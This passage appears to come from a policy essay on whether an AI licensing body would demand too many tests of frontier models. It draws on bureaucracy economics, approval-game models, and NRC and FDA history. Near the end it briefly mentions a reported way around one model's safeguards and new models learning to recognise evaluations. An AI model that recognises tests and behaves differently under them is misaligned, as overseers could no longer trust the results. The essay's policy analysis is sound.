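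Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, kept the assumption that officials are self-interested but questioned whether a bigger budget serves their interests. An increase benefits the whole bureau, but only some officials do the work of winning it, so an official may do better by improving her own job. In what Dunleavy calls bureau-shaping, senior officials try to make their organisation small, expert and close to political power, with interesting work. They pass routine jobs to contractors or other agencies.

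Researchers who evaluate AI models seem likely to engage in bureau-shaping. Many would rather invent a new test of deception than supervise routine runs of an old one. But a small, elite body could still place a heavy burden on developers. It could design the tests itself and require developers to run them, which would hold down its budget and spare its staff the routine work. It might also require experimental tests because its staff find them interesting.

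Some agencies turn work down. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), argued that agency heads often value autonomy more than growth, and avoid tasks that would bring rivals or critics, or confuse the agency's mission. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, though the work would have brought it money and agents. An AI body might likewise prefer a narrow remit in weapons and cyberattacks to a broad one that included bias, copyright and children's safety. That would limit the kinds of test it required, but not the number of tests within its field.

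According to Weimer, Niskanen eventually accepted that some bureaucrats are zealots for what their bureau produces, and described himself as having been a zealot for efficiency. Someone who joined an AI testing body because she feared a catastrophe might ask for more tests even if each one made her own job harder. That could be over-testing, but if she is right about the harm, the tests may be justified.

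### What studies of real budgets found

The evidence for the budget-maximising model is weak. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected appraisals from the model's first two decades, and Weimer, citing that volume, calls the model's record mixed. Burke (2006) writes in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* that most empirical tests have shown the model to have limited validity. Niskanen himself, in a 1996 reassessment that appeared in Russian as *Пересмотр*, called the general theory of his 1971 book clearly incomplete.

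Nobody can observe the efficient output directly, so Niskanen tried an indirect test and looked at what happened to appropriations when the government merged bureaus. In some cases the merged bureau received more than the separate ones would have, which he took as a sign that size brings bargaining power. Conybeare preferred to look at how strongly demand for public services responds to their price, an elasticity that should be at least one if bureaus maximise their budgets. In a survey of three studies, only 6 of the 19 estimates were above one. Taken literally, the other 13 imply that bureaus produce even more than a budget-maximiser would want, which makes little sense as a bargaining outcome. Most of the studies covered local governments, whose councils may know more about their bureaus than Congress does about a federal agency.

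Surveys of officials do not support Niskanen's assumption either. Julie Dolan, in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), found that senior federal executives tended to want less public spending than the general public did, even in their own departments' fields. Officials may seek more in a budget meeting than they say they want in a survey, but the finding still counts against a theory that assumes nearly all of them want larger budgets.

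The present American testing centre has a small budget, so it does not appear to be exploiting its sponsor, Congress. That is weak evidence about how a future licensing body would behave, because the centre cannot block a release and Congress loses little by underfunding it. Companies that need a licensing body's consent may themselves lobby for it to have enough staff to answer quickly.

### When the developer pays for the tests

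In Niskanen's model, a bureau pays for what it produces, but under approval regulation the developer bears most of the cost of testing. This arrangement is a more serious problem than officials' desire for a larger budget, because it affects even officials who don't want one.

If the developer in the example now runs the tests, the body pays a flat $10,000 per test to write the instructions and read the result. The budget would cover the body's costs for up to 90 tests, but additional tests have no value to the sponsor after 50, so the body stops there. The efficient number is still 20, because the tests use the same evaluators and computing power as before and only who pays for them has changed. The 50 tests are worth $2.5m and cost $3.25m in total, so society would be $750,000 better off with no tests at all.

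A conscientious official, unlike the ambitious one, wants no more money and compares the value of each test with what the body spends on it. She keeps adding tests until the next is worth only the $10,000 the body spends, so she stops at 45 tests. A body that wants slack also chooses 45, by the same arithmetic. When the body paid the full cost, both would have chosen the efficient number, 20 tests.

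| How the body or its sponsor decides | Tests if the body pays the full cost | Tests if the body pays $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Compares value with everyone's costs | 20 | 20 |
| The sponsor pays one price per test and chooses how many to buy | 24 | 25 |
| The body compares value with its own spending, or wants slack | 20 | 45 |
| The body wants the largest budget and makes the only offer | 40 | 50 |

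The table also suggests that a sponsor choosing how many tests to buy can hold the number to 25, even when the developer bears most of the cost. This is because the sponsor pays the body a single price well above the body's own cost. If the price fell to the $10,000 that the body spends, the sponsor would choose 45 tests unless it cared about the developer's costs. An overseer therefore needs to look at those costs as well as the body's accounts.

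It can still be fair to make developers pay for the tests, since they profit from the models and taxpayers may see no reason to finance the testing. A developer that expects a large testing bill may also design a safer model or decide against building a dangerous one. The problem arises only when the person who chooses the tests ignores their cost.

### One side decides and the other pays

A developer can give up on a product that has become too expensive to test, but the bureau model treats the developer as passive. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models approval as a game between two players. An "informer", such as a drug company, pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether or not the product is good. An "evaluator" pays nothing for the research and decides whether to approve the product, gaining from approval if the product is good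 and losing if it is bad.

Both players start with the same estimate of the probability that the product is good, and research moves the estimate up or down. The firm stops research and drops the product if the estimate falls to a lower limit, s, and gets approval if it reaches an upper limit, S. Society's best limits are those that a single decision-maker would choose if she received both players' gains and paid for the research. Henry and Ottaviani compare these limits with the results of three sets of rules.

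- The firm can apply only once, and the evaluator must answer yes or no. The firm does just enough research to reach the evaluator's break-even point, where approval and refusal look equally good.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more research. Since more information costs it nothing except delay, it sets S above the break-even point.
- The evaluator announces S before the research begins and must keep to it.

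Under the second set of rules, the firm does more research on a product that is going well, but gives up sooner on one that is going badly, because a higher S makes success more distant and more expensive. Some of the products it drops are good. The evaluator thus causes the firm to over-test promising products and under-test doubtful ones, and the total number of tests could rise or fall.

An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance chooses a lower one than it would apply if it could keep asking for more research. It loses little by being slightly more lenient, and it gains research that the firm would otherwise have abandoned. The firm also gains, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that neither side is worse off than under open-ended requests. But once a product reaches the announced standard, the evaluator will be tempted to break its promise and ask for one more study.

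If research costs anything, all three sets of rules produce too many false refusals, and the most occur when the evaluator can keep asking for evidence. False approvals depend more on how expensive research is and how harmful delay is. If research is free and delay does no harm, a firm that can demand a single yes or no gets too many bad products approved, and a standard fixed in advance gives the best possible result. But once research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, society does better if the evaluator can refuse but cannot ask for more evidence, because those requests would do more harm than the bad products they would catch.

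The hypothetical frontier model in the previous section shows how the conflict arises. Releasing that model was worth $5bn if it was safe and cost $50bn if it was dangerous. Suppose the developer earns $2bn from release in either case, so that the public gains $3bn or loses $52bn. A body that counts only the public's share will refuse a model with more than a 5.5% chance of being dangerous, while one that also counts the developer's share will allow up to 9.1%. A model that has passed one test and failed another has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous, so the first body would refuse it and the second would allow it.

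They also differ on the second test. When everyone's gains are counted, the test has no value, because a fail should not stop the release. For a body that acts only for the public, a fail changes the decision, and the test brings the public an average gain of about $27m per model. It costs the developer about $100m in lost releases, not including the cost of running the test. An official who requires the test is following her mandate, but it is over-testing when everyone's costs are counted.

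Telling the body to count developers' gains and costs wouldn't always lead to an easier standard. Henry and Ottaviani also examine a regulator that acts for society as a whole, and so counts the firm's gains and costs. They find that when a firm stands to earn a great deal from approval, it may run trials that are valuable to itself but not to society. The regulator should then commit to a tougher standard to discourage those trials, and should prevent research on very unpromising products altogether. Frontier developers, with billions of dollars at stake, might be in this position, and might keep paying for new studies of a doubtful model in the hope that one will persuade the regulator.

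Parts of Henry and Ottaviani's model fit frontier AI poorly. It assumes that both sides see every test result. Carpenter and Ezell note that models of approval regulation usually assume the regulator can observe each test and knows its cost, which is close to true of drug trials because companies have to register drugs before studying them in people. An AI developer can run thousands of evaluations privately and show the regulator only the favorable results, which weakens the case for letting developers decide when the evidence is sufficient. Henry and Ottaviani also treat approval as irreversible, which suits an AI system with published weights better than one the developer can switch off.

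However, frontier AI systems lose value quickly once a competitor releases a better one, so delay is probably more expensive than it is for most drugs. This strengthens the case against letting the body ask for more tests indefinitely. It does not support letting developers release whatever they like, since the evaluator in the model can always refuse approval.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

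The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks like the clearest case of a sole regulator that profits from its own delays. Nobody may build a commercial reactor in the United States without its permission, and it charges applicants for each hour its staff spend on a review, at a standard rate of $318 in fiscal year 2025. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the NRC of conducting long reviews that maximise its fees and hold back nuclear power.

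Reviews by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are long and expensive. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, and the rule certifying the design took effect in February 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500m and two million hours of work preparing the application, which was about 12,000 pages long, and gave the NRC's auditors over two million pages of supporting material.

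Fees are a small part of the expense of getting a nuclear reactor approved. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that designing a reactor and getting it certified or licensed could cost $1bn to $2bn. Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees made up $50m to $75m of that, or about 3% to 8%. Much of the rest is engineering that any responsible designer would do anyway, so only part of the total is a compliance burden.

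The NRC also gains less from an extra billed hour than the accusation implies. Congress sets its budget and requires it to recover most of the money from the industry. The NRC charges applicants by the hour and recovers most of the rest through annual fees on existing licence holders. If its staff bill more hours to one applicant, that mainly reduces what other companies owe that year. The agency can use a heavy workload to argue for more staff in the next budget, but it does not keep the extra fee as a company would.

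Fees may also weaken oversight by Congress, because legislators have little reason to ask whether reviews are too long when the agency costs taxpayers almost nothing. Staff questions also cost applicants far more than the hourly bill, because engineers have to run analyses and write answers. A reviewer who spends two hours on a question could create two hundred hours of work for the company. This would happen even if the NRC charged no fees, since the reviewer doesn't pay for the company's work either way.

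The timing is also evidence against fees as the main cause of the burden. Requirements for reactors multiplied in the 1970s and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Taxpayers still paid for most of the NRC's budget then. Congress began to require the industry to pay a substantial share of the budget in the mid-1980s and nearly all of it in 1990. These fees came too late to have started the burden, though they could have made it worse.

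Law and technical novelty explain more. The law requires an environmental review and a hearing before the NRC can issue a construction permit, even if nobody opposes the project. Many of the NRC's technical rules were written for large water-cooled reactors, so the designer of a different type has to show why a rule should not apply or how the design meets the rule's purpose another way. NuScale's second design, a more powerful version of its first, offers a rough test of the effect of novelty. The NRC approved it in May 2025, about 22 months after accepting the application. For the first design, the staff's evaluation alone had taken about 41 months from acceptance. The NRC still charged by the hour for the second review, but its staff already knew the technology. The second review also led to a design approval without the later step of writing a certification rule, so the two reviews were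 not identical.

Recent reforms have addressed several causes at once. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also reduced the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants, to $148 starting in October 2025. Trump's order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and directed the NRC to enforce it by capping the hourly fees it could recover, so the agency would have to cover any further hours from its own resources. The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

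Reviews did speed up. In May 2024 the NRC accepted TerraPower's application for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and planned to review it in 27 months. The staff finished the safety evaluation in December 2025, after about 18 months. They had announced the faster schedule that July, before the lower hourly rate took effect, so the rate cut probably had little to do with the speedup. The deadline, pressure from the White House and the new mission statement are all plausible causes. It is unclear from the shorter schedule alone whether the staff dropped unnecessary questions or useful ones.

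## Blame for approving and blame for refusing

An official who gains nothing from a larger budget may still ask for too many tests, because she expects more blame for approving a harmful product than for holding up a good one. If a drug regulator approves a harmful drug, doctors can identify some of the patients it injured and newspapers can print their names. If the regulator holds up a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families seldom learn that a treatment existed. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market foundation FEE, uses the term "invisible graveyard" for these deaths.

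Legislators and journalists judge officials mostly by the harm they can see. An official who knows this has a reason to give more weight to the harm from a false approval than to the harm from a false refusal. She may also do so unintentionally. A drug regulator hears from injured patients, who write to her and testify at hearings, but not from people who would have benefited from a drug they never heard of, so she may underestimate how many such people there are. In either case, she sets a higher standard for approval and asks for more evidence.

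Asking for one more test also suits her better than refusing outright. She does not yet have to defend a final decision, and if the product later does harm, she can point to the extra test as a sign of care.

The argument fails if people who lose from a refusal can make themselves heard, or if the official's superiors worry about delay as much as about harm. It also assumes that, without fear of blame, she would ask for about the right amount of evidence. If she would ask for too little, that fear could bring her closer to the right amount.

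### How much bias it takes

In the invented example of two successive tests, the second test was worth nothing because models that passed the first and failed the second were still worth releasing. Releasing them had an expected gain of $233m per model reviewed and an expected loss of $160m. An official who counts the gain at half its value puts it at about $116m, which is less than the expected loss. She therefore holds these models back and believes the second test is worth the difference, about $44m per model reviewed.

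An official will demand the second test if she counts forgone benefits at less than about 69% (160/233) of their value. She would demand a third test of models that had passed both only if she counted those benefits at less than about 14%. A mild bias can therefore explain one unneeded test, but explaining a long list of them takes an extreme bias or some other cause, such as officials not paying for the tests they require.

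An official can also be biased toward approving models. If pressure to approve led her to count forgone benefits at more than about 3.3 times their value, she would release even models that had failed the first test. She would then see no point in running the test, though it is worth $555m per model.

When an official requires an extra test, outsiders cannot tell from the test alone whether she fears blame or expects a somewhat worse disaster, since either would lead her to require it. Estimates of the harm from a dangerous AI model vary widely, so critics of a licensing body would struggle to prove that it required any particular test out of fear of blame.

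### Reputation and complaints

Before co-writing *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter studied how regulators protect their reputations. His history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the agency draws much of its power from its standing with several audiences, including Congress, drug companies, doctors, scientists and patients. These audiences differ in whether they judge the agency by the results of its decisions, the quality of its science, the fairness of its procedures or its protection of people, so a decision that pleases one may offend another.

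The FDA's reputation for caution owes much to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she judged it poorly tested, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Carpenter's theory implies that an agency will be cautious when the audiences it most depends on fear harm more than delay, but not that regulators will always be cautious.

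Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, offers a formal model in which the fear of criticism makes officials too lenient. Her example is an official who regulates an electricity company. The company's costs are either high or low, and only the company knows which. The official gets a signal that is usually right, and more often right if she is able. She can be tough, by opening a review to cut prices, or generous, by leaving prices alone. Toughness is the right choice if costs are low, and generosity if they are high. Her payoff is:

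U = W + δμ after a good decision

U = δμ after a bad one

- W is her satisfaction at having decided well.
- μ is the probability that her peers and future employers give to her being able.
- δ is how much she cares about their opinion.

The company makes it known that it will publicise any decision that was wrongly tough and keep quiet about any that was wrongly generous. This doesn't trouble an able official, who is usually right and gains credit when a tough decision draws no complaint. A less able official is more likely to be exposed when she is tough, so she sometimes chooses generosity whatever her evidence shows. She doesn't always do so, because if less able officials were always generous, their peers would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and she would gain by making one. Overall, officials are generous too often, and more so the more they care about reputation.

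Leaver tested the model on American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Commissioners with longer terms have less reason to worry about their next job, so the model predicts that they will open more price reviews when companies' costs are falling. If companies were bribing commissioners instead, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because a bribe would buy more years of favourable treatment. She found that longer terms led to more reviews. When costs were falling fastest, a six-year term instead of a five-year one raised the probability of a review by about 12 percentage points, but it made no difference when costs were rising fastest. Adding a year to the term also saved the average household about $20 a year in electricity bills.

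For a licensing body, demanding another test would be the tough choice. If the developer could later show that the test was pointless, a nervous official would lean towards requiring too few tests. Fear of blame pushes drug regulators towards more testing, because injured patients expose false approvals. In both cases, officials avoid the mistake that somebody can expose. But Leaver's evidence comes from electricity prices, and a commissioner who sets a price wrongly does not cause a disaster.

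### Requirements that pile up

Fear of blame may also affect which tests stay on the list. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. One of their four main explanations is the "cautious regulator" problem, in which regulators tighten the rules after each scandal or accident and rarely loosen them, even where they could do so at little risk. Scannell and colleagues suggest that the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, may be a leftover requirement of this kind.

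An official has little to gain by removing a requirement. If she drops a test and a product then causes harm the test might have prevented, people will blame her, but hardly anyone will notice the saving if nothing goes wrong. The list of required tests can therefore grow even if every test on it was worthwhile at first.

The American drug law of 1962 fits part of this account. Congress had held hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value, but Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that it would have acted without thalidomide. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's decision. Neither change dealt with the danger of thalidomide, a safety problem that the FDA had caught under the old law. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers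 who believe that even the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

The law did address another failure. Before 1962, a company could hand out an unapproved drug for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The 1962 law gave the FDA control over such trials and required patients' consent.

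According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages with its application for a drug in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The law passed only in October 1962, so it probably explains little of the jump that year. The drugs also differed, and a pill that healthy women take for years needs more evidence than a cough medicine.

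Regulators do sometimes loosen a rule. The FDA normally limits the chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that, under the agency's draft guidance, companies and the FDA could in some cases agree on trial designs that don't have to meet this limit. The companies would have to justify those designs in other ways.

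### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman tried to determine whether the 1962 law left patients better off. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he fitted an equation to data for 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

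A comparison with Britain supports Peltzman. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If scientists everywhere had been running out of easy discoveries, the British figure should have fallen too. Peltzman thought the comparison might understate the effect of the American rules, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also faced them.

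Even so, Peltzman's prediction rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation explains that drop by market changes and predicts a recovery, but if it missed some other cause, he blamed the law for too much of the shortfall that followed.

Fewer new drugs might still be a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by false claims would have bought less of a new drug once they had some experience with it. He found little difference between demand soon after a drug's introduction and demand four years later, and concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962. He estimated that the law saved about $100m a year by reducing waste, but caused losses of $300m to $400m from fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another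 $50m from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

Seidman points out that these figures depend on a long chain of assumptions. He also says that doctors generally learn little about a drug from their own experience, since they don't run large controlled experiments. If so, steady demand is weak evidence that a drug works, and the law may have prevented more waste than Peltzman thought. The 1973 article leaves out safety. In a longer study, Peltzman compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major new treatments, but Seidman calls that comparison highly speculative.

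Even if every figure were right, Peltzman's results would not establish that officials were avoiding blame, because Congress wrote the requirement to prove that drugs work and the FDA had to enforce it. Public anger over thalidomide may have led to an excessive burden, but if so, it did so mainly by influencing legislators.

### The best error rate for each disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked how strict a drug trial should be if the aim is to do patients the least harm. In a standard trial, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. The same figure applies to mild and fatal diseases alike, and Montazerhodjat and Lo say that drug researchers took it over from other industries, manufacturing in particular. They looked instead for the false-approval rate and the trial size that together make the expected harm, H, as small as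 possible:

H = ½(Nc₁α + nc₁) + ½(Nc₂β + nγNc₂)

- N is the number of people with the disease.
- n is the number of patients who get the drug in the trial; as many others get a placebo or the existing treatment.
- α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes.
- β is the chance that an effective drug fails.
- c₁ is the harm to a patient who takes an ineffective drug with side effects.
- c₂ is the harm to a patient who goes without an effective drug.
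- γ is the loss from delay for each patient added to n, set at 0.00004.

The halves reflect an assumption that the drug is as likely to work as not. c₂ is the number of deaths from a disease plus the years people live with disability because of it, divided by the number of deaths and cases. The same formula, applied to the side effects of medical treatment, gives a c₁ of 0.07 for every drug. Going without an effective drug is therefore about ten times as bad as taking an ineffective one for pancreatic cancer, but somewhat less bad for prostate cancer.

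| Disease | Harm of going without an effective drug (c₂) | Best false-approval rate | Patients who get the drug in the best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug | – | 2.5% | 1,345 |

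The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) finds that the usual 2.5% limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five. It puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

A standard can be too strict without requiring too much testing. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is larger than the standard trial in the table, even though its pass mark is usually easier to meet. A larger trial misses fewer effective drugs, and for a common or deadly disease that is worth the wait. The calculation includes only harm to health, and adding the financial cost of the trials would make the best ones smaller.

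The results for the five milder diseases count against the blame argument. An agency that feared blame for harmful drugs should be too strict for every disease, especially those whose patients could manage without a new drug. A habit of using the same threshold for them all explains the pattern better. But the FDA has often asked for two successful trials, partly because the 1962 law uses the plural "investigations". An ineffective drug has about a 0.06% chance of passing two standard trials, which is stricter than the best rate for any of the 25 diseases.

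The best rate also depends heavily on the assumptions. If a drug for pancreatic cancer has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of this kind of method, discusses how to weigh the two errors against each other. It compares the problem to a criminal trial, where the answer depends on whether the penalty is execution or a fine.

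Companies would also react to an easier standard. Suppose a drug trial costs $50m and approval would bring in $1bn. A company that knows its drug is useless would run the trial if it had a 10% chance of passing, because the expected revenue would be $100m, but not if the chance were 2.5%, because the expected revenue would be only $25m. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore recommends a false-approval rate of about a quarter of the ratio of trial cost to revenue, or 1.25% in this example. Frontier models can earn far more than their tests cost, so by this reasoning they call for a strict standard. But a company can't cheaply produce dozens of frontier models and submit them all, hoping one passes.

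### When delay gets the blame

People harmed by delay are sometimes visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs. Later that month the agency issued rules, which officials had already been preparing, to speed up treatments for life-threatening diseases. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the diseases they treated had wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. This is evidence that officials respond to complaints about delay, but respond less to patients who have no organisation.

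The same pressure can lead a regulator to approve a product on weak evidence. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that patients' groups had campaigned for, although almost all of the agency's outside advisers had judged the evidence of benefit inadequate. A regulator can therefore be too strict with one drug and too lenient with another, depending on which groups are following the decision.

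Academic critics can also make delay more visible. The economist Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's findings in a 1973 *Newsweek* column, as *Reason*'s *Spotlight* (1976) recounts, and FDA officials had to answer them at Senate hearings. The libertarian magazine described the $300m to $400m loss as sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. Peltzman had estimated the loss from what buyers would pay for new drugs, not by counting deaths.

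Elected leaders can also make caution risky for an agency, as President Trump did when he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up its reviews. An official who expects that kind of pressure may worry more about a late decision than about a small chance of an accident after she has left office.

Giving false approvals a heavy weight is sometimes correct. If a model's weights are public, or the harm it causes can spread from one system to another, the body cannot undo a mistaken approval, while it can usually reverse a refusal a few months later. But an official who has already counted this irreversibility in her estimate of the harm should not add a further margin for it. Carpenter and Ezell add that anyone who imagines a worst case should also consider how people would respond to it, since their response may reduce the harm.

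### Blame in frontier AI

A company that cannot release a frontier model is much easier to notice than a patient who never hears of a drug. It can publish the model's test scores, tell its customers what they are missing and point to a similar model on sale abroad. Some losses would stay hidden, such as a medical discovery that the model would have helped researchers make sooner. But a few rich developers can complain on behalf of nearly everyone who loses from a refusal, and they will do so whether or not the refusal was a mistake.

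AI developers may find it harder than the company in Leaver's model to prove that a refusal was a mistake. That company can show what its costs really were, but nobody can observe what an AI model would have done if the body had allowed its release, and a developer can choose which of its own tests to show. An official can also protect herself by keeping her reasons secret, which is easy if the tests concern weapons or cyberattacks.

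The victims of a wrongly approved model may be harder to identify than those of a wrongly approved drug. A criminal might use several models to write malicious software, and investigators might never learn which one mattered. Even if they did, the official who approved it could argue that another model would have done just as well. Officials will therefore probably fear little blame for harms such as fraud, which many models could assist, but a lot of blame for a catastrophe that investigators trace to one model. A body that responded to blame would over-test for such catastrophes and could neglect harms such as fraud.

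Complaints can also come from a developer's rivals. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable model after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. The government relented within weeks, after private talks with Anthropic, and the model returned with tighter restrictions. Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, objects that outsiders don't know what made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe. Without a public standard, they can't tell from either company's complaint whether the officials were too cautious or too lenient.

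Governments also fear falling behind other countries in AI, and a delay to a leading model gives them an immediate reason to criticise the licensing body, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened does not. In its first years, the body would therefore probably face more complaints about delay than about danger, and might test too little. A serious accident could quickly reverse that pressure, as thalidomide did for drugs and Three Mile Island did for nuclear reactors. Legislators would then probably require tests for whatever had just gone wrong, and officials would have little reason to remove those tests later, even after new models had learned to recognise them.

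## One body, several bodies or a choice of certifiers

A developer that can choose its evaluator can avoid one that keeps requiring useless tests. The argument that a single body over-tests therefore depends partly on developers having no alternative. But a single body can also spare developers from having to satisfy several bodies in turn, so its effect on the compliance burden depends on what it replaces.

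The alternatives differ in how much power each organisation has. Under joint consent, a developer needs approval from every body, much as a builder may need separate permits for planning, fire safety and drainage. Under a choice of certifiers, any of several bodies can approve a product and the developer picks which one to use, as medical device manufacturers do in Europe.

### Why several vetoes can cost more than one

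The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the economics of joint consent in 1838, using brass, an alloy of copper and zinc, as his example. If one company controls all the copper and another all the zinc, each sets its price without regard for the other's sales, and brass costs more than if one company controlled both. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, applied similar reasoning to officials who take bribes for permits and concluded that governments too weak to control their agencies would suffer extremely high levels of corruption.

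Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, give a formal version, set in a car park beside a village. One person sells green tickets, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both to park. With testing burdens in place of ticket prices, the model becomes:

S = 1 − P

Gᵢ = pᵢ(1 − P)

- P is the total burden on each project, as a share of what the most valuable project is worth.
- S is the share of projects that go ahead. Project values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and developers abandon any project worth less than P.
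- pᵢ is the burden that body i imposes.
- Gᵢ is what body i gains.

A single body maximizes P(1 − P) by choosing a burden of P = 1/2. Above that, it loses more from the projects that developers abandon than it gains from the extra burden on the rest. With two bodies, each does best by imposing half of what the other leaves, so p₁ = (1 − p₂)/2 and p₂ = (1 − p₁)/2. Solving these equations gives a burden of 1/3 each. In general, n bodies impose a total burden of n/(n + 1).

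| Bodies that must consent | Burden from each | Total burden | Projects that go ahead | Combined gain of the bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

Two bodies together ask for more than a single body would, even though each asks for less, because neither counts what the other loses when a developer gives up. The bodies themselves end up worse off too. Going from three bodies with vetoes to one cuts the burden by a third and doubles the share of projects that go ahead.

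These fractions are not forecasts. If projects were worth up to $5bn, the single body in the model would impose a burden of $2.5bn on each, more than it can cost to design and license a nuclear reactor. The burden is so high because the body cares only about what it gains from imposing it. It would still choose 1/2 if it gained only one cent per dollar of burden, but an official who gained so little would probably care more about other things, such as whether useful products reached the public. Buchanan and Yoon warn that officials who issue permits may not seek such gains, and that the law may let them refuse only with cause, but they think the model still gives a partial insight into overlapping agencies.

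The bodies in the model also act independently. If the two agreed on a total burden of 1/2, each would gain 1/8 instead of 1/9, so they have a reason to make a deal. Buchanan and Yoon assume they can't, and add that an official devoted to a cause may not want one. A common superior, such as a president or a legislature, could still make agencies coordinate.

In the car park model, the price that is best for a single owner is also best for society, because each extra car makes the car park less convenient for everyone else. This result doesn't carry over to AI. Releasing one model doesn't generally make others less useful, so there is no reason to think that 1/2 is the right burden for AI models. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) goes further, arguing that Buchanan and Yoon's model is incorrect on its own terms and that single ownership is not the best remedy where the resource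 is knowledge.

Burdens can also increase when no official gains from them. In the invented example used for the bureau model, the efficient number of tests was 20, which were worth $1.6m and cost $1m. Suppose two conscientious bodies each require those 20 tests and insist on using their own evaluators. The developer then pays $2m for 40 tests, which are still worth only $1.6m because the repeats add nothing. If each body accepted the other's results, the developer would pay for only 20 tests, so an agreement to share results could save as much as a merger.

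### What a second opinion is worth

A second body may catch a dangerous model that the first has missed, a benefit that the permit model leaves out. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 were dangerous, and a test caught 80% of the dangerous ones while wrongly failing 5% of the safe ones. Suppose two bodies each run an independent test of this quality and approve every model that passes it. Under a choice of certifiers, a developer whose model fails with one body tries the other.

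| Arrangement | Safe models released, out of 980 | Dangerous models released, out of 20 | Average value per model if the harm is $50bn | Average value per model if the harm is $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 931 | 4 | $4.46bn | $3.86bn |
| Two bodies that must both consent | 884 | 0.8 | $4.38bn | $4.26bn |
| Two certifiers, either of which may approve | 978 | 7.2 | $4.53bn | $3.45bn |

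Excluding the cost of the second test, a choice of certifiers does best if the harm is $50bn, because the second certifier approves 47 safe models that the first would have held back. If the harm is $200bn, joint consent does best. A single body could achieve either result by requiring both tests or by allowing a retest, so these results alone don't justify having more than one organisation. The argument for a second body depends on it having different blind spots. If it uses the same prompts and methods as the first, the three arrangements will give much the same results.

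### One ethics board in place of many

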